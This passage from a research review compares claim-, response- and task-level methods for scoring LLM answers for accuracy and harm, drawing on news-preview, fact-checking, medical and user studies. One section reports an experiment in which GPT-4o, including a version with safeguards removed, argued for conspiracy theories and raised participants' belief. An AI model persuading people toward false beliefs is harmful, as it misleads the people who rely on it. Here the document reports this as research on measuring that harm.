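Reasoning at length made the smaller Qwen model much more sensitive but also much more likely to raise false alarms. It only increased false alarms in the larger one. The task is probably harder in practice, because the researchers had removed the previews on which GPT-4.1 and Gemini disagreed, but the strongest models available in late 2026 may do better than these.

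Li and colleagues also looked at why previews mislead. Two experts listed five causes, and a language model assigned one to each of the 500 misleading previews in the test set. Missing background or conditions accounted for about two thirds of them (323 by the count in the appendix). False impressions of cause, timing or scale were much rarer.

The missing background often fits in a few words. When GPT-5 rewrote the 500 headlines, making each at most three words longer, 78 percent of the previews stopped being misleading by the study's own test. When it also had to keep the headline's style and structure, the figure was 54 percent. Most of the remaining failures probably came from the picture, which GPT-5 couldn't change, or from the word limit.

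### Detecting half-truths

Professional fact-checkers already consider missing context when they rate a statement. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) describes the scale used by the American fact-checking site PolitiFact. A statement is rated "true" only if it is accurate and leaves out nothing significant. "Half true" covers partially accurate statements that omit important details or take things out of context.

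*Debating the Unspoken* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a politician who reduced the national debt by 15 percent after it had risen by 20 percent in the same term. If the debt started at 100, it rose to 120 and then fell to 102. The claim of a 15 percent cut is accurate but misleading, because the debt was higher at the end of this period than at the start.

*The Missing Parts* (Tang, Wang and Tung, 2025) treats detecting half-true claims, which mislead by omitting relevant evidence, as a separate task. It provides a dataset of about 15,000 political claims, with the evidence and an inferred account of what each speaker wanted people to conclude. It also introduces TRACER, an add-on for existing fact-checking systems that infers the intended conclusion and estimates whether the omitted evidence undermines it. Adding TRACER raised F1 on half-true claims by up to 16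 points.

TRACER assumes that someone has already collected all the relevant evidence. Tang, Zhang and colleagues instead used a search program to find 20 passages for each claim. In their system, RADAR, one copy of a language model plays a politician who builds the best case for the claim from those passages. Another plays a scientist who looks for what the politician's case leaves out, and a third acts as judge. The table shows RADAR's F1 with GPT-4o-mini on the claims from *The Missing Parts*.

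| Evidence | True claims | Half-true claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 59.3 | 61.1 | 92.0 |
| Found by search | 45.6 | 56.5 | 87.6 |

With evidence found by search, a single copy of the model without RADAR's debate scored only 41.5 on half-true claims. But RADAR still did much better on false claims than on half-true ones. Part of this gap arises because a high F1 is easier to reach on a common label, and the overall accuracy of 77.7 percent implies that "false" makes up roughly 70 percent of the labels. On a second set of claims, AVeriTeC, RADAR scored 85.1 on false claims and only 23.8 on the category that includes cherry-picked evidence.

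Giving GPT-4o-mini complete evidence raised its half-true score by less than five points. This suggests that the model has trouble judging whether a missing fact changes the claim's meaning, as well as finding that fact. GPT-4o-mini is a small, older model, so a stronger one may judge this better.

A list of common omissions could also help a grader notice what an answer leaves out. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025) identified eight kinds of omission in a sample of 1,000 English and Chinese news articles, including missing background, missing comparisons, unmentioned consequences and played-down risks.

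### What journalists found in chatbots' news answers

Headlines and politicians' claims are short. For whole chatbot answers, the largest body of evidence comes from EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) is an alliance of public broadcasters, and 22 broadcasters from 18 countries took part. In May and June 2025, they put the same 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages. Journalists then rated 2,709 answers on five criteria:

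- whether the facts and quotations were accurate
- whether the cited sources supported the claims
- whether the answer separated opinion from fact
- whether it added a point of view that the cited source didn't express
- whether it gave a non-expert enough context for an answer that was complete and not misleading

For each criterion, the journalists recorded no issues, some issues or significant issues. They found at least one significant issue in 45 percent of the answers and an issue of any severity in 81 percent. Sourcing was the most common significant problem, at 31 percent, followed by accuracy at 20 percent and context at 14 percent.

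The choice of criterion changes how the assistants compare:

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

On accuracy alone, all four products were between 18 and 22 percent, but when whole answers were judged, Gemini had a significant problem about twice as often as any of the others. Most of this difference is in sourcing. A claim-level grader could detect sourcing problems by comparing each claim with the source the answer cites, but FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore look up their own evidence, so they would accept a true claim with an irrelevant link.

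Other problems are harder to find by checking each claim separately. When asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Copilot also mentioned his resignation as an adviser to President Trump and wrongly implied that the salute had caused it. The Finnish broadcaster Yle noticed that assistants often combined articles from different dates into one potentially misleading story. A BBC reviewer criticized Gemini for offering an explanation when the honest answer was that nobody knew. The assistants refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions, including extra ones that individual broadcasters added.

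The 14 percent for context isn't a measure of how many answers misled people using only true statements. It also includes plain omissions, and an answer with a context problem might contain false claims too.

In the published figures, 45 percent of all answers had a significant issue and 31 percent had a significant sourcing issue, so at most 14 percent had a significant context problem without a sourcing or accuracy problem. The true figure could be much lower, because accuracy problems could account for some or all of that 14 percent.

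The BBC had run a smaller study six months earlier, so it could compare its ratings over time. The share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51 to 37 percent. Context problems fell from 22 to 13 percent and accuracy problems from 31 to 25 percent, so on these ratings the assistants improved more at giving context than at getting facts right. The comparison is rough because it covers only 362 answers from the first study and 237 from the second, and the BBC used paid versions of some assistants in the first study.

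The reviewers also worked for broadcasters that have a stake in how chatbots use their journalism. Most prompts asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, so the results may differ from what users get with ordinary prompts. All four companies have since replaced the models.

### Can a grader check what an answer implies?

Defenders of claim-level scoring reply that an implied claim is still a claim, so a grader could write down what a reader would conclude, add it to the list and check it like any other. Several of these systems already do something similar. TRACER infers the speaker's intended conclusion, and OMGuard writes out what a reader would understand from the preview. *Latent Causal Void* (2026) describes a misinformation detector that states the missing fact, so that it can reason about the fact's content as well as its absence.

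This works only if people broadly agree on what an answer implies. Chiang and Lee had two people read the same biographies, and the two readers agreed on how many individuals a reader would perceive in 90 percent of Llama's, 90 percent of Tulu's and all of ChatGPT's. They agreed less often, 74 to 85 percent of the time, on whether individual facts had support. But each model had only ten biographies, and nearly all of Llama's read as the life of one person, so two people who answered "one" by default would have agreed almost every time. The result for ChatGPT is more informative because its biographies usually described more than one person.

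Li and colleagues report even broader agreement, with a kappa of 0.81 among three people who reviewed the labels on the news previews. However, the reviewers saw the model's interpretations and verdict before giving their own, which may have pulled them towards the same answer. The researchers had also removed the previews on which the two labelling models disagreed. The reviewers still disagreed about the Taksim Square headline. One thought the preview wasn't misleading, because the headline already suggested a major military operation and the article didn't change that impression enough.

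Predicting what a reader will believe may be easier than explaining how a message misleads. In *RCMN* (2026), a benchmark of misleading public messages, models could often infer the likely interpretation from a claim and its context. They were much less reliable at identifying how the message misled, especially when it did so by omission. Li and colleagues found a related pattern when they gave models GPT-4.1's account of what readers would understand. This raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy by 13 percentage points but barely changed the results of larger models, whose main difficulty was deciding whether a preview was misleading.

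Adding implied claims also makes the splitting problem worse. The text limits which stated claims a grader can extract, but the knee answer could imply that the treatment works, is safe for everyone, is popular and is worth the price. A grader that added all four would give a different score from one that added only the first. Restoring context to each claim doesn't settle which implied claims to add. An evaluator could add only the conclusions that bear directly on the user's question, and give those more weight than the claims around them, but would then have to decide what the user needed to know.

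Readers can also draw different conclusions from the same answer. A doctor who sees that 70 percent of patients felt better will ask about the comparison group, while a patient may not. This difference hardly matters for the three-sentence answer, because most people considering the treatment would draw the same false conclusion. Graders would find it harder to agree on the answer that describes the treatment's comforts for five sentences and then says that it doesn't work. Some readers would come away correctly informed, but others would still book an appointment, and a grader would have to decide which group to score the answer for.

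## Which unit best tracks harm to users

To find out which unit best tracks harm, researchers would need to score the same answers by claim, by response and by task, and separately measure harm to the people who read them. If they built the measure of harm from one of the scores, that score would have an unfair advantage.

Harm can mean three things here:

- **Potential harm:** experts read an answer and rate what could happen if someone followed it.
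- **Changed beliefs or decisions:** researchers show people answers and record what they then believe or choose.
- **Actual injury:** someone follows an answer and gets hurt.

An answer that experts rate as dangerous doesn't always harm the user. For example, an expert would give that rating to an answer that allows twelve painkiller tablets a day, but a user who checks the packet won't take that many.

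As of December 2026, no published study appears to have compared scores from all three units with any of these kinds of harm. The closest studies compare one or two scores with experts' ratings of potential harm.

### Scores compared with experts' ratings

*Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether LLM graders could recognize medical answers with harmful omissions. Clinicians had already listed the omissions in 540 answers about prenatal care and young adults' mental health, and rated how much harm each omission could cause. About a third of the answers had an omission that clinicians rated moderate or worse.

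The graders scored each answer on a three-point scale, on a five-point scale of potential harm, or against a checklist that the grader wrote for the question. The researchers measured how often a grader ranked a complete answer above an incomplete one, where guessing would give 0.5. The results ranged from 0.49 to 0.56, and the checklists did no better than the simpler scales. On a second set of answers, from HealthBench, the best result was 0.66.

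When a grader and a clinician both marked an answer incomplete, they fully agreed on what was missing 24.6 percent of the time. For an answer about lifting weights during pregnancy, the clinician flagged the lack of a warning about dropping a weight on the abdomen, while the grader flagged the lack of advice on when to stop exercising. The study didn't test claim-level scores, and its strongest grader was GPT-5 Mini, so it can't show which unit best tracks harm. It does suggest that a task-level score is a poor measure of harm when a weak grader writes the checklist.

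Wrong answers also differ in how much harm they could do. In *Measuring Epistemic Resilience of LLMs Under Misleading Medical Context* (2026), clinicians rated correctness and potential harm separately for 89 cases with planted misinformation. They put 38.2 percent of the answers in the worst category and rated another 46.1 percent as wrong but with low or moderate potential for harm. Counting wrong answers would treat these two groups alike.

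Ratings of harm also depend on what the expert is asked. In *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026), a clinician reviewed 56 answers and called only one unsafe, but rated the potential harm from eight as serious or life-threatening if someone acted on them without further clinical input.

### Potential harm in NOHARM

The most detailed evidence on potential harm comes from NOHARM, the medical benchmark by Wu and colleagues. It is based on 100 electronic consultations, in which a generalist doctor writes to a specialist for advice. Each case also has ten variants with changed details that shouldn't affect the advice, for a total of 1,100 tasks.

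For each case, the researchers listed actions a doctor might take, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. Three physicians rated each of the 4,249 actions from 1 to 9:

| Rating | Meaning | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 7, 8 or 9 | the answer should recommend it | leaving it out is a mild, moderate or severe omission |
| 4 to 6 | uncertain | none |
| 3, 2 or 1 | the answer should not recommend it | recommending it is a mild, moderate or severe error of commission |

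An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it that way. Otherwise it drops to moderate.

The main results cover 20 language models and four clinical AI tools that search medical sources. Depending on the system, following the advice could have led to severe harm in 2.9 to 24.6 percent of cases. Omissions accounted for more than 80 percent of the severe errors.

Wu and colleagues also calculated that a doctor doing nothing had the potential for severe harm in 37 percent of cases, a higher rate than for any of the models. Yet an empty response would pass a test for false statements, which is strong evidence against judging the safety of medical advice by such a test alone.

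Such tests can also miss dangerous advice. In one example case, a woman with advanced skin cancer had a severe reaction to an infusion of the drug nivolumab. The weaker of two sample answers, from Gemini 2.5 Pro, recommends giving the next infusion with precautions. VeriScore, for example, would not check this recommendation, because it skips advice when it extracts claims.

### How NOHARM weights errors

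NOHARM's main score gives mild, moderate and severe items weights of 1, 8 and 24. Uncertain actions get a third of a point. The formulas are:

weighted precision = weight of appropriate actions recommended / weight of all listed actions recommended

weighted recall = weight of appropriate actions recommended / weight of all appropriate actions

The overall score is F1, which combines precision and recall. An answer gets half credit for a partly correct action, such as the right drug at a different dose.

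Suppose a case has four appropriate actions. Omitting one would be a severe error, omitting another would be moderate, and omitting either of the other two would be mild. Two answers each recommend three of the four, plus one inappropriate action that could cause mild harm.

| | Leaves out the severe item | Leaves out a mild item |
|---|---|---|
| Unweighted precision and recall | 3/4 and 3/4 | 3/4 and 3/4 |
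| Weighted precision | 10/11 = 0.91 | 33/34 = 0.97 |
| Weighted recall | 10/34 = 0.29 | 33/34 = 0.97 |
| Weighted F1 | 0.44 | 0.97 |

The two answers score the same without weights, but when weights are applied, the answer that leaves out the most important action scores less than half as much as the other. The size of the gap depends on the weights chosen. Weights of 1, 2 and 3 would instead give scores of 0.67 and 0.86.

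Wu and colleagues chose the weights 1:8:24 because nearby weights produced almost the same ranking of models. This is a good reason for a leaderboard to use these weights, but it doesn't show that a severe error does 24 times as much harm as a mild one.

NOHARM can't show that task-level scores predict harm better than other scores do, because its harm rates and F1 come from the same expert ratings. NOHARM also warns against reading the harm rates as real-world event rates. Its strict LLM grader often counted an action as omitted when the answer only implied it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might arrange without a reminder.

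### What physicians did with the advice

Wu and colleagues also ran a randomized study in which 101 generalist physicians each wrote plans for six cases: two with conventional resources and no AI, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. The researchers scored the plans with the same rubrics they used for the models.

The physicians' plans scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI. But they still scored below the leading models working alone, partly because the physicians often left out appropriate actions that GPT-5.4 had suggested. Adding all of GPT-5.4's recommendations to the physicians' plans would have produced higher scores than either the plans or those recommendations alone, so the physicians had thought of useful actions that GPT-5.4 hadn't given them.

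A high score for the model's text would have overstated how much of its advice reached the final plan. The study measured only potential harm, because no patient received the plans.

### What the public did with the advice

Members of the public lost even more of the information. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems, such as a sudden severe headache. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group, who could use whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

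Given the full descriptions, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3 percent. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2 percent. They were no better than the control group at choosing what to do and worse at naming conditions.

The conversations show where the information went missing:

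| How often the model named a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given the whole description | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| In conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |

The average fell by about 26 percentage points from the first row to the second. Users often left out symptoms. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information. The average fell by at least another 34 points between the conversation and the participant's final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34 percent were correct, and participants were not much better at picking out the correct ones.

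The researchers needed the control group to find this out, because scoring the model's text alone could not have shown it. A test that supplies the full description misses what real users forget to mention. Scoring the real conversations would show the effect of those omissions, but not which suggestions people accepted. Even a complete record of their decisions wouldn't show whether the model had helped, because that depends on how well people do without it.

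Medical exam questions and simulated patients were also poor substitutes for testing with real users. Bean and colleagues compared users' scores with the models' scores on exam questions about the same conditions, and found several cases with exam scores above 80 percent and user scores below 20 percent. They also replaced the participants with language models playing patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 percent of the time, and their results on each problem didn't predict how well people would do on it.

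The study used 2024 models and imaginary illnesses, so the percentages may not apply to current chatbots or to worried patients. Newer models may ask better questions and explain their advice more clearly, but researchers will still need to test them with people to find out whether this helps.

### False claims and changed beliefs

The evidence is more favourable to claim-level scoring when the harm is a false belief. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) measured both the accuracy of a model's claims and their effect on people. Participants chose a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers told the model to argue for or against it. A separate model with web access rated the accuracy of each claim from 0 to 100. It also classed 91 percent of the theories as false.

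The table shows the conversations in which the model argued for the theory. Belief is on a 100-point scale, and a claim counts as false if its accuracy rating is below 40.

| Model | Average claim accuracy | False claims | Average rise in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | 65.0 | 26.5% | 13.6 points |
| Standard GPT-4o | 67.5 | 22.8% | 11.9 points |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate | 85.6 | 5.9% | 4.6 points |

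Telling standard GPT-4o to use accurate arguments cut the share of false claims by about three quarters and the rise in belief by about 60 percent. In this experiment, the claim-level error rate was a useful guide to harm.

Belief still rose when most of the claims were accurate. Misleading framing could explain this, but so could the remaining false claims. The conversations averaged 12 substantive, checkable claims, so a 5.9 percent error rate would leave about 0.7 false claims in each. The instruction may also have made the model argue less forcefully. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare conversations with and without false claims.

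Research on social media suggests that misleading framing can matter more than falsehood when enough people see it. In a 2024 *Science* study, Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand examined how Facebook content affected Americans' intentions to get a COVID-19 vaccine. According to VaccineNation's *Study investigates Facebook vaccine misinformation*, they combined how many people saw a story with how persuasive it was.

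MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) reports that unflagged content that encouraged doubts about vaccines had an estimated 46 times the effect of misinformation that fact-checkers had flagged. The unflagged content was less persuasive but much more widely seen. If it were half as persuasive and had 92 times as many views, for example, it would have 46 times the effect. As an example of such content, Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* gives an accurate article about a healthy young person who died after vaccination, which is very rare.

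This study concerns social media posts, so its figure can't be applied to chatbot answers. Fact-checkers don't check every post, so some unflagged content may have been false. The study measured people's intentions, not missed vaccinations or illness.

Its method is still useful for chatbots, because total harm depends on how often people see an error as well as how bad it is. A slightly misleading answer to a common question could do more damage than a dangerous answer to a question that almost nobody asks. Error rates on deliberately difficult prompts don't account for how often users ask those questions.

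### Weighting claims by importance

Some researchers still evaluate individual claims but give more weight to important ones. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks how many planets are in the solar system. An answer that says "nine" but gets many other details right can still have high precision.

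The VITAL metrics use GPT-4o to label the claims that are vital to answering the question. To test the metrics, the researchers had GPT-4o remove or falsify the most important fact in thousands of answers. The table shows results for questions with a single correct answer.

| Measure | Original answer | Key fact removed | Key fact wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 82.6% | 82.8% | 76.6% |
| Precision, vital claims only | 72.8% | 72.2% | 48.7% |
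| Recall, vital facts only | 52.4% | 27.5% | 36.7% |
| Answers with an unsupported vital claim | 45.0% | 42.2% | 89.5% |

Removing the key fact had almost no effect on FActScore, and falsifying it lowered the score by only 6 percentage points. Precision on vital claims fell by 24 points when the key fact was wrong, but only the recall measure changed clearly when the fact was missing. The measure in the last row best separates wrong answers from the originals, although it also flags 45 percent of the originals. It combines two units by using claims to decide what matters and then judging the whole response.

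The test may overstate how well the metrics work, because GPT-4o both chose which facts to change and decided which claims were vital. A claim's importance to an answer is also different from the harm it could cause if wrong. The number of planets is vital to that question, but getting it wrong is unlikely to hurt anyone.

*VetScore* weights claims by potential harm instead. A language model rates each claim from 1 to 5 by how much damage it could do if it were wrong and a vet acted on it. The method raises this rating to the power of 2.426, so a claim rated 5 counts about 50 times as much as a claim rated 1. The score is the share of the total weight that belongs to supported claims.

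Suppose an answer has nine level 1 claims and one level 5 claim about a dose. The weighted score is about 15 percent if only the dose claim is unsupported, and about 98 percent if only one of the minor claims is. Plain precision would be 90 percent in both cases. But the method still can't catch omissions, such as a missing warning, because it only weights claims that appear in the answer.

### Who sets the weights

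Wanner and colleagues do not specify how to set such weights. In *Beyond Precision*, a language model rates how relevant each fact is to the question and how central it is to the topic, and the evaluator decides how to combine the two ratings. *MAD-Fact* (2025) gives a fact more weight if more of its reference models mention it. This avoids the need to rate importance, but it would give little weight to an essential warning that most models omit.

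Experts can set the weights, but they disagree more about how harmful an error would be than about whether the evidence supports a claim. In the *VetScore* study, agreement among veterinary experts and students was 0.467 on harm and 0.623 on support, where 1 is perfect agreement. LLM graders may not agree with each other any more than experts do. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites research in which agreement between LLM graders on absolute scores was only 0.042, although each model's own scores were consistent.

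An evaluator can avoid some of these choices by reporting only the severity of the worst problem in an answer. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) does this because a severity scale ranks errors but doesn't establish how many minor ones equal a serious one. On its scale, telling someone to stop their insulin rates 5 and suggesting a saline rinse rates 1. An answer containing both rates 5, no matter how many other harmless suggestions it includes. The paper also reports how many categories of risk are present, since an answer with one serious problem can have the same maximum as an answer with several.

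Importance weighting is therefore a useful compromise for errors in what an answer says. To cover omissions, an evaluator must also list the facts or actions the answer should contain and weight them, which makes the claim-level score close to a task-level one.

### Choosing a unit for each use

**Reference lookup.** When someone looks up a date, a definition or a legal limit, the claim is the best unit, provided the score gives most weight to the claim that answers the question, because the user often takes one fact and ignores the rest. For questions with a one-line answer, the evaluator should also report how often the model is wrong on the questions it does not decline.

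Users are unlikely to filter out the errors themselves. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), models were equally persuasive when arguing for true and false answers if people had little confidence in their existing beliefs. People often look things up because they lack that confidence.

When users act directly on medical, legal or financial advice, the main measure should be a task-level score that weights errors by severity and includes omissions. The "do nothing" result in NOHARM shows how much potential harm a count of false statements can miss.

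A task-level score can miss errors that nobody listed in advance. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) criticizes HealthBench for this, because there are almost limitless ways to give bad medical advice. The evaluator should therefore also report the share of responses with any serious error. Developers should then test the advice with people, because Bean and colleagues found that a model's good results when tested alone didn't carry over to its users.

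If a doctor or lawyer checks a model's draft before using it, the harm comes from the errors that remain after the review. The best measure is the share of reviewed drafts that still contain a serious error or omission. A model that makes a few subtle mistakes could be more dangerous than one that makes many obvious ones.

Claim labels still help during the review because they show the expert where to look. *VetScore*, for example, can flag unsupported claims with high potential for harm. Omissions need a separate list, and the reviewer may accept some false alarms to miss fewer problems. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) suggests that penalizing missed risks more than false alarms could better reflect the harm each causes. But many false alarms take time to check and could lead reviewers to ignore real problems.

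These recommendations rest mostly on medical evidence and on ratings of potential harm. A deadline left out of legal advice may be easier to identify than a test left out of medical advice, and financial losses are easier to measure than changes in health. The best weights, and perhaps the best unit, could differ between fields.

### A study that could settle the question

A direct test could start with several versions of each answer. One would be accurate and complete, and each of the others would have one change: a trivial false claim, a serious false claim, a missing warning, or true statements in a misleading order. Researchers would score every version by claim, response and task, with and without severity weights, before showing it to anyone.

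The researchers would then randomly assign people to read one version and make a decision, with a control group using their usual sources. The best unit would be the one whose scores most accurately predicted bad decisions on questions and models the researchers had not used to set the weights. In part of the study, participants would need to describe the problem to a live chatbot in their own words, since fixed answers would hide the losses that Bean and colleagues found. For drafts, the participants would be experts, and the researchers would measure the errors left after their review.

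Such a study is practical if the outcome it measures is a decision. Researchers would need about 1,500 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in wrong decisions from 45 to 40 percent, at the usual 5 percent significance level. Injuries are much rarer, so detecting a fall from 1 in 1,000 users to 1 in 2,000 would take about 47,000 people per group.

Researchers also couldn't ethically give dangerous answers to real patients. They could test the deliberate errors in imaginary cases, then follow people who already use different chatbots and record the answers they get and what happens to them afterwards. Because these people would have chosen their own chatbots, the researchers would need to account for differences in their health and in their questions. The comparison would be fairer if a health service introduced a new chatbot at different clinics in random order,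 and the same records could show whether the scores predicted both decisions and injuries.
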